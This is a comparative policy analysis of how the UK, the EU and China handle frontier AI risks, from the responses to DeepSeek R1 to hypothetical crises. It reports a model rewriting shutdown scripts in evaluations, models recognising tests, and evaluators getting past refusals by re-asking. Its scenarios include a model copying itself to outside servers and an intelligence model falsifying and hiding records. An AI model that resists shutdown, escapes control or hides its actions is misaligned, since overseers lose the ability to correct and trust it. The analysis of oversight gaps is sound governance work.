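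Chinese rules also make it unlikely that other governments would hear first about a Chinese discovery. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws in their products to MIIT within two days of learning of them. The same rules forbid people to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The NCSC will have no Chinese partner to brief it through classified channels if a laboratory in Shanghai finds another weakness in widely used encryption.

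## How the UK, the EU and China responded to DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, run and modify for free. DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, and that training had cost only about $5.6 million. Within days its chatbot app topped the American App Store. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in market value, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators around the world reacted to DeepSeek.

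R1 tested the division of responsibilities because people could either use it online or download it. The app and website sent users' questions to servers in China, which worried data protection authorities and officials responsible for protecting government secrets. Companies that ran the downloaded model on their own computers sent no data to DeepSeek. But DeepSeek could not withdraw those copies or control how people used them, so any dangerous ability in the model was permanently available.

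### Britain's advice and the question of a ban

Feryal Clark, then Britain's AI minister, told Bloomberg that downloading DeepSeek was "a personal choice", but that people should be alert to the risks and know how their data would be used. Officials were also privately urging businesses to be careful, according to Claims Journal (2025), which carried the interview.

Ministers in other departments said little more. On 10 February, Baroness Chapman responded for the Foreign Office to questions about DeepSeek's links to the Communist Party, its censorship and its possible military uses. She said that data entered into the model would go to China and come under Chinese law, and referred the public to the NCSC's advice. She added that the NCSC could assess such technologies, but she would not comment on individual cases.

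Patrick Vallance, then a science minister, answered the broadest question, about the risk DeepSeek posed to national security. In a one-sentence reply, republished in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2025), he said that AISI tests advanced systems "wherever they come from, and whether open or closed". He did not say whether AISI had tested R1 or found anything.

MPs also asked the Cabinet Office whether it would ban DeepSeek from government devices. Abena Oppong-Asare, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that departments already had to meet mandatory security standards and that only approved AI tools should process government information (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). Australia had by then banned DeepSeek from all government devices, calling it an "unacceptable risk" (Capital Brief, *Labor bans DeepSeek from all government devices*). When an MP raised the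 Australian ban, Oppong-Asare said that Britain kept new technologies under review (Parallel Parliament).

The existing rule made a ban partly redundant, since officials already could not lawfully give government information to an unapproved chatbot. The rule offered less protection against the app itself, which could collect information about a phone even if its owner never entered government information. The Department for Work and Pensions evidently thought the general rule insufficient. In May 2025 it began to let staff use AI tools for official business but told them not to try to access DeepSeek, according to Civil Service World's *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*.

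That February, LBC (2025) described a new National Security Unit for procurement, which reviews government suppliers and can block them from contracts. Those powers did not cover DeepSeek's free app, because downloading it required no government contract. Britain therefore had an agency that could assess the app, an institute that could assess the model and departments that could each set rules for their staff, but no minister publicly brought their findings together.

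### Europe's data protection authorities

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first European body to issue an order to DeepSeek. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante (2025) called this reply entirely unsatisfactory, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

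DeepSeek had already removed its app from Italian app stores, but people could still reach the service through its website. The Garante's order was still in force a year later, when Christakis and Raj published their study. The order did not cover the downloadable model, because an Italian company running R1 on its own servers sent DeepSeek no personal data to process.

Authorities in Ireland, France, Greece, Croatia and several other countries also questioned DeepSeek or opened inquiries. In February the board that coordinates them expanded its ChatGPT task force to cover AI more broadly. The authorities' most concrete success came in May, when Greece's authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, as foreign companies serving Europeans must. DeepSeek appointed a Viennese firm a week later.

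Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to bring its data handling into line with EU law or withdraw its apps from Germany. When DeepSeek did not comply, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June. She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets people report such content to a platform but leaves the platform to decide what to do. Both companies left the app in their German stores.

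Christakis thinks Berlin relied on the wrong part of data protection law. The commissioner objected to transfers of data to China. But under the European authorities' own guidance, the rules on transfers do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users. DeepSeek would still have to obey the other rules, including those on security, which Italy had invoked. The weakness in Berlin's argument may have made it easier for Apple and Google to do nothing.

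South Korea's regulator achieved more than its European counterparts. At its request, DeepSeek suspended downloads there in February 2025. The company also stopped sending users' questions to another Chinese company, and it resumed downloads ten weeks later. Christakis and Raj suggest that the regulator had a more credible record of enforcement and that DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. If they are right, European authorities struggled partly because they approached the company country by country.

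Some EU governments acted separately to protect their own offices. Belgium told federal employees to uninstall DeepSeek after its cybersecurity centre assessed the risk, and the Netherlands barred civil servants from using it on work devices because of espionage concerns. The Czech national cyber agency issued a formal warning, which legally obliges critical infrastructure operators to assess the risk and take precautions. The government then banned DeepSeek from state administration. These were sensible responses to espionage, but none required anyone to find out whether R1 could help an attacker.

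### The AI Office and the computing threshold

The EU's AI Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors, according to an internal document cited in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that European officials also feared R1's success would encourage other companies to neglect safeguards to release small models quickly.

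When R1 came out, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were six months away, and the Commission's power to enforce them was more than 18 months away. The EU's AI Office could read about R1, test a downloaded copy and talk to DeepSeek, but it could not require the company to answer.

Even with those powers, the Office would not have received an automatic notification, because R1 was probably well below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

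6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The estimate is about a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's report on V3 also gives the training time, 2.79 million chip-hours, which allows a rough check. Dividing the estimate by that time gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the chip's maximum at the precision developers most often use. That rate is plausible for a large training run.

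R1 was made by training V3 further, and the legal total would include the computing power used for this. To reach the threshold, the further training would have had to use about twice as much computing power as V3's training. DeepSeek later said the further training cost $294,000, a small fraction of V3's cost. Producing synthetic data could also add to the total, but it would have to add an enormous amount to bring R1 to the threshold.

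If the rules had been in force, the Commission could still have designated R1 based on its capabilities. R1 was widely reported, but an efficient model from a less famous developer could go unnoticed for months. A model with V3's design would cross the compute threshold only after training on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as V3.

In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computing power, while many other models were probably already above the compute threshold. He wanted to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with tests of what models can do. R1 supports adding tests more than adjusting the threshold, because any threshold low enough to cover R1 would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous.

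### China's support for the company

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting on the day of R1's release where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders for comments on the government's annual work report. On 17 February he attended a symposium that Xi Jinping held with the heads of leading private companies. Official accounts said both meetings were about the economy. The invitations were a strong sign of approval for the founder of a company less than two years old.

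Local governments acted on this signal. In February, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's models to help with official paperwork, and other cities announced similar projects. Hospitals also adopted the models, so quickly that a group of Chinese medical researchers asked in the journal *JAMA* that spring whether it was "too fast, too soon". The CAC did not issue guidance on how government bodies should use AI models until October.

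The leadership also seems to have wanted to protect DeepSeek. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in March 2025 that some employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports. Shortly before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. Neither report established who had ordered the restrictions on DeepSeek's staff. The restrictions were probably meant to stop know-how from leaving China, although DeepSeek had recently released the model itself to the public.

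At least one Chinese body issued a warning. In early March a cybersecurity centre under the police ministry said that many organisations were running DeepSeek's models through Ollama, a popular free program, without changing its unsafe default settings. This could let outsiders steal data or use the organisations' computing power. The advice was useful for installing the models but did not address what they could help people do.

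The CAC's registration rules applied to DeepSeek's public chatbot, but they do not clearly apply to publishing a model's parameters. There is no public evidence that any Chinese authority examined whether R1 could help with weapons or cyberattacks before its release, or asked DeepSeek to delay the release.

### Which risk each system saw first

| | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public concern | Users' data going to China | Users' data going to China | Economic value of the company |
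| First official action | Advice from ministers | Order from Italy's data protection authority | Meetings with national leaders |
| Use by officials | No general ban, but barred in one department | Barred in several countries | Rapid adoption |
| R1's dangerous abilities | AISI could test them, but no result is publicly known | AI Office was watching, without powers | No test before release is publicly known |

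The UK, the EU and China each dealt first with the risk that an existing body knew how to handle. European data protection authorities had been enforcing the GDPR since 2018 and had ordered changes to ChatGPT in 2023, so Italy could act in two days. The UK's NCSC had long experience of Chinese technology. Chinese leaders were used to supporting companies that reduced the country's dependence on America.

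Governments had a reasonable case for starting with data protection. Millions of people were typing personal information into the app, while nobody had shown that R1 could cause a catastrophe. R1 was probably not capable enough to cause one, but governments could not have known this without testing it. They also acted first on the risk that was easier to reverse, since a regulator can suspend an app and make a company delete data but cannot recover a model that people have already copied.

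The European restrictions also did little to limit DeepSeek outside the West. Christakis and Raj cite a 960% increase in downloads in the nine months after R1's release, and Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia. If a downloadable model helped attackers in either country, they could use it against European targets whether or not Italy restricted the app.

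### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI published its first detailed comparison of open and closed models' cyber skills in July 2026, 18 months after R1. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, matches each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then measures the time between their releases.

The evaluation used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need a cybersecurity expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

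The researchers also ran a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and they lacked the active defenders of a real network.

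AISI estimated from these results that the gap was four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January 2025, when R1 came out, and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. Defenders who can use the best closed models therefore have less time to repair weaknesses before attackers can download open models with similar abilities.

Price makes the gap more worrying. At advertised prices, one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts could help only with steps that the model sometimes gets right. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's staff got around this by asking again.

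AISI did not claim that the gap would keep shrinking. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI could not predict from the comparison when open models would match them. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart gives some reason to doubt that they would do so soon. The two bodies found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American models (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks.

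### A new DeepSeek release today

If DeepSeek released a stronger open model in December 2026, AISI could start testing it the same day and would have a tested method for comparing it with closed models. It could warn ministers and the NCSC within days or weeks. AISI has no publicly known agreement for earlier access to DeepSeek's models, and no British body could stop the release.

The EU's position has changed the most. The AI Office could demand DeepSeek's safety documents for a new model, evaluate the model and prepare an order to restrict or withdraw it. If the Commission classed it as a systemic-risk model, DeepSeek would also lose the AI Act's exemptions for open models. However, DeepSeek has not signed the Code of Practice, and it once told an EU regulator that European law did not apply to it. An order could stop DeepSeek from offering the model in Europe but would not delete copies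 people had already downloaded. To prevent those downloads, the Office would have to act before release, when its powers are most open to challenge.

In China, the most specific rules for the release would be DeepSeek's own. On 3 December the company published a policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It now approves a model's online service and the publication of its parameters separately. In each of the four areas, staff compare the new model with the best open and closed models already available, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes:

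- **L1:** a model weaker than the best open model can go out under standard procedures.
- **L2:** a model at least as strong as the best open one, but short of the closed frontier, needs further risk analysis, safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** a model that reaches the closed frontier also needs the committee's approval, and evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines.

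DeepSeek will also test models without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download a model don't get those filters (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)). These tests address the main difference between the app and the downloadable model, a difference governments struggled with in 2025.

Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense, since publishing a weak model adds little danger if a stronger one is already freely available. But the standard loosens whenever a competitor publishes something more capable, so a model that needed the committee's approval one month could qualify for standard procedures the next without having changed. If several companies used the same rule, each could justify its release by pointing to the others.

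The tiers also rank models by capability rather than behaviour. In November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not veto, found that the latest V4 Pro had less dangerous capabilities than the best open models in all five areas tested. It would therefore probably count as L1. Yet it rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests without filters and in 12% with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised such tests, so the figures may not reflect its behaviour in real use.

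DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from its management, security, legal, policy and technical teams, and may invite outside experts. Its members probably understand the model better than any official does, but they work for a company whose leader has met Xi and whose products many local governments use. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses of the most capable models. If the committee approved a dangerous release, the CAC could act against the chatbot in China, but the parameters would already be on computers abroad.

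## Four risks traced through the three systems

Four hypothetical cases can show where each system has a responsible body and where it has none. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that a government can describe what it would have to do in a crisis more reliably than it can rank possible crises. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. The analysis below is based on the law and public documents as of early December 2026.

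### An unreleased model escapes

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model. The model copies itself onto rented servers in London, Frankfurt and Shanghai, and the company cannot switch the copies off.

No British law requires the company to report this. AISI's access agreements are voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public even when a developer refuses access. Britain might hear from Washington before it hears from the company. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reviews company policies in which Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about some models, while Google DeepMind promised to inform "appropriate government authorities".

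AISI could assess the model if the company cooperated, but ministers could not give the company orders. To make the London data centre disconnect the model, they would need emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, at least until the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becomes law. The Cabinet Office would probably lead the response.

In the EU, the answer depends on whether the AI Act covers the model, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out an argument for covering models that a company uses only internally:

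1. Companies seldom use a model by itself. They connect it to tools, data and computers, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
3. The duties for models would therefore begin when employees start to use the system, even if no customer can.

The argument matters because companies may use a model internally for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. But Pistillo treats the question as open, and the argument fits this case badly because the developer in this case was still testing its model and the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU. If the Act does not apply, the German authorities can deal with the servers in Frankfurt, but no EU body has authority over the developer.

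In China, the CAC's incident rules would require a company to report within hours if the model seriously damaged its network. The CAC would coordinate the response, and the government could restrict the local network with the State Council's approval. The government could not give orders to an American developer, and no Chinese body is responsible for assessing the model. The standards committee TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI in September 2025, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity, but they are meant for companies that offer AI services. Zhang and colleagues recommend that authorities and computing providers monitor for models that copy themselves, which suggests that such monitoring is not yet routine.

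### A downloadable model helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model and offers a chatbot based on it. Two weeks later, researchers discover that the model can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon.

AISI could discover this itself, because it can download the model without permission. It would tell ministers and the security agencies, but none of them could order the company to withdraw the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the powers Britain lacks. If an attack followed, the Home Office would lead on the terrorism and the health department on the outbreak, with COBR coordinating them.

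The EU has more legal tools. The Scientific Panel could alert the Commission, the AI Office could evaluate the model under Article 92, and the Commission could stop its supply in the EU under Article 93, though people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. National authorities would treat patients and investigate the attackers. A 2022 regulation on cross-border health threats also lets the Commission recognise a public health emergency for the whole EU.

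China has the most authority over this company, but no published rule requires a laboratory that finds the danger to report it. The CAC is the body most able to act against the chatbot, and could do so under its generative AI rules, but those rules do not clearly cover the published parameters. China is clearer about who is responsible for biological dangers in general. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, puts the party's national security leadership in charge of final decisions and sets up a coordination mechanism that includes the health, agriculture, science and foreign ministries. The law does not name the CAC as a member of that mechanism.

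Chinese developers promote open models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That argument is much weaker for biology, because security teams can sometimes repair software within hours, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

### Agents attack hospitals and power grids

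Suppose operators in Leeds, Lyon and Chengdu discover at the same time that AI agents are disabling hospital and power grid computers. Attackers built the agents on an American model sold in Britain and the EU.

The operators in Chengdu must report to their supervising department and the police by ten o'clock. Those in Lyon have until Tuesday morning under the EU's NIS2 law, and those in Leeds have until Thursday morning under Britain's 2018 rules, though most would call for help much sooner. The developer may learn even later that it played a part. If it has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, it then has two days to tell the AI Office.

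Each country has specialists who can examine the attack: the NCSC and AISI in Britain, the cyber agency ANSSI in France, and CNCERT in China. Who would take command is also roughly clear. In Britain, the health and energy departments would work through COBR. The French government would run its own response and coordinate with its neighbours. In China, the CAC and State Council would run the response.

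All three governments would want the developer to shut the agents down. The Commission could order it to restrict the model, but probably not within hours. British ministers could only ask. Chinese officials could block the agents' traffic but could not compel an American company to shut them down.

Ministers in London and Paris would answer to their parliaments for the hospitals, and the responsible commissioner would answer to the European Parliament for the model. Chinese officials would answer mainly to their superiors. Victims might struggle to get compensation. The British committee lists liability and redress as gaps, and Yablonskaya explains that China's highest court holds providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault.

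### A security service loses control of its own model

Suppose Britain's GCHQ, France's foreign intelligence service (the DGSE) and China's Ministry of State Security each use a frontier model to search intercepted messages. In each service, the model begins to alter records and hide what it has done.

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 puts GCHQ under a secretary of state, in practice the foreign secretary, who could order it to stop using the model. AISI could help only if GCHQ asked. The NCSC would normally be the obvious body to investigate a compromised government network, but it is part of GCHQ. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could question the agency afterwards, mostly in private.

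In France, the armed forces minister is responsible for the DGSE, and a parliamentary delegation oversees the intelligence services. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes the DGSE's system, and the DGSE would have no duty to warn the AI Office about a flaw that the public version of the model might share.

The CAC's generative AI rules cover services for the public, so they would not apply to the Ministry of State Security. The National Security Law of 2015 puts the party's national security leadership in charge of national security decisions, so the Central National Security Commission could order the ministry to stop. The armed forces have a separate reporting channel. The Asia Society describes military teams, set up in 2018, that look for useful commercial technology and report on it to their own superiors. The civilian ministry might not hear of the same problem in an army unit.

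### The responsible bodies compared

| Case and task | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escaped model:** noticing | Nobody with a right to be told | AI Office, if the Act applies | CAC, once a network suffers serious damage |
| Assessing | AISI, if the developer agrees | AI Office, if the Act applies | Nobody named |
| Ordering the developer | Nobody | Commission, if the Act applies | Nobody |
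| Emergency | Probably the Cabinet Office | National governments | CAC |
| Answering | Prime minister or AI minister | Depends on whether the Act applies | Officials, to their superiors |
| **Weapon model:** noticing | AISI | AI Office and Scientific Panel | Nobody with a clear duty |
| Assessing | AISI | AI Office | Nobody named |
| Ordering the developer | Nobody | Commission | CAC for the chatbot; unclear for the parameters |
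| Emergency | Home Office and health department | National governments | Health authorities and police |
| Answering | Ministers | National ministers and a commissioner | Officials, to their superiors |
| **Attack:** noticing | Sector regulators and NCSC | National authorities | Supervising departments and police |
| Assessing | NCSC and AISI | National cyber agencies and AI Office | CNCERT |
| Ordering the developer | Nobody | Commission | Nobody |
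| Emergency | Health and energy departments, through COBR | National governments | CAC and State Council |
| Answering | Ministers | National ministers and a commissioner | Officials, to their superiors |
| **Security service's model:** noticing | GCHQ | The national service | Ministry of State Security |
| Assessing | GCHQ, and AISI if invited | The national service | Ministry of State Security |
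| Ordering the service | Foreign secretary | National minister | Central National Security Commission |
| Emergency | GCHQ | The national service | Ministry of State Security |
| Answering | Foreign secretary | National minister | The ministry, to party leaders |

The case of the security service's model turns out similarly in all three systems, because each service would have to discover and judge its own mistake. The systems differ more clearly in the other cases.

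### British expertise without statutory powers

Ministers can order GCHQ to switch off a model, but they cannot order the company that developed it to do the same. This lack of power determines the UK outcome whenever a risk involves a developer.

AISI's lack of powers is typical of such institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the Centre for Future Generations, adds that Britain built its institute from scratch, with flexible staffing based partly on lessons from the pandemic.

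The design has clear advantages. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), AISI is trusted enough to test models before release, with more access than any other independent body has had. Its place near the head of government also saves time. November's letter, for example, reached the prime minister within a day. Scientists who understand a new danger may also be more useful than powers Parliament designed for an older one.

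But quick access to the prime minister helps only if the prime minister can act. *Signals in the Noise* also warns that close cooperation with companies can reduce willingness to enforce rules. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. The lack of powers matters most when agents are attacking hospitals and the developer hesitates, and less once thousands of people have downloaded a weapon model.

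### EU powers without security knowledge

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, March 2025) compared AISI and the AI Office function by function. The Office could supervise compliance with rules and investigate breaches, while AISI could do neither. Both were meant to evaluate models, but AISI had evaluated 16 and the Office none. The Commission has since gained the power to require an evaluation, but has not publicly reported using it.

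The best reason to prefer the EU's design is that its regulator has legal powers, so it does not depend on a company's goodwill or one leader's interest. This matters especially when a company has something to hide. When the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI in September, Britain had to negotiate. A developer that ignores the Commission's questions risks a fine, and the duty to answer will still exist under the next commissioner.

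But the powers take time to use. Christoph treats the EU's law on online platforms as a precedent. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. That pace may be acceptable when a company documents its model badly, but it would be far too slow if agents were switching off a power grid.

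The AI Office also has to know what to look for. For the weapon model, that includes what terrorists still need to learn, but the Office would have no right to get this information from national intelligence services.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI and the Office share incident reports and risk-monitoring results, but keep separate any evaluations that need sensitive information. This would help the Office learn of escapes and cyberattacks. It would help less with weapons, because the information the Office lacks there is sensitive.

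### Chinese authority without a named evaluator

The CAC can stop a public service, the Ministry of State Security can supply intelligence, and the party can make them work together. But if two state laboratories disagreed about the weapon model, no published rule would determine whose judgement the CAC should follow. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified a group of government-linked institutions doing similar work to the British and American institutes. China has since brought several of them together in CnAISDA without putting one in charge.

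The case for coordinating several regulators looks strongest in the response to the agent software OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. CNCERT warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data, and MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that attackers could take it over. Each body dealt with the part it understood, without having to wait for officials to decide who was responsible.

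OpenClaw's faults were relatively easy to see, though. A model's knowledge of weapons can stay hidden until someone tests for it, and coordination cannot replace that testing. China's experts know of the more distant dangers. TC260 warned in September that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can foresee or control. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks.

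### When overlapping regulators help

Scholars have long disagreed about whether a government should give a task to one body or several. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication, arguing that an organisation with only "the absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives an example from American offshore drilling. If the drilling regulator enforces its safety rules badly, a coast guard inspection of the same rig may still find the problem.

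The protection depends on the bodies making different mistakes. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan on the engineering principle that unreliable parts can form a reliable system if they are independent. Suppose three bodies each miss a danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

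0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that all three rely on the developer's safety report, and that 10% of such reports are misleading enough to fool everyone. The chance becomes:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008) ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

Adding a fourth body that reads the same report would barely help. Similarly, a model that recognises tests could fool several laboratories at once. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. An intelligence report or a hospital's account of an incident would be more useful than another laboratory test of the same kind.

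Overlap can also make each body less careful. Freeman and Rossi cite an argument that when two agencies have the same job, the most common result is that one abandons it. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) uses a mathematical model in which a political leader chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. In the model, several agencies can help if none shares the leader's aims, but they may achieve less than one agency if each relies on the others to do the work.

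Ting also finds that overlap can be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency. That condition fits China's party leadership better than the Commission, which cannot take national security away from member states. On that logic, Xi needs fewer overlapping regulators than most leaders. But the model covers only whether agencies pursue the leader's aims. Landau's argument still applies to whether they catch a danger the leader has never considered.

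Disagreement between agencies can be useful too. *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (Government Executive, 2018) quotes legal scholars who argue that conflict is most constructive when it brings different expertise and information into a decision. AISI and the NCSC could therefore improve an assessment by arguing over whether a model is dangerous, but they would only waste time by arguing over who should telephone the developer while AI agents are disabling a hospital. Overlap seems most valuable for noticing and assessing risks, and least valuable for giving orders and running an emergency.

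Separate bodies can reach a decision without being merged. Freeman and Rossi think consolidation can create as many problems as it solves, and prefer rules for how agencies work together. One such rule requires an agency to respond publicly to another's advice, and a stronger one requires it to get the other's agreement before acting. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, describes a permanent need to balance combining decisions against splitting them up.

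Requiring a public response would help with several of the gaps in these cases. A British minister would have to explain why the government had not acted on an AISI warning, and the CAC would have to explain why it had let a service launch after a state laboratory put the model in its red zone. Requiring agreement would be riskier because a second body could delay an urgent order, so it would make more sense for a planned release than for an attack already under way.
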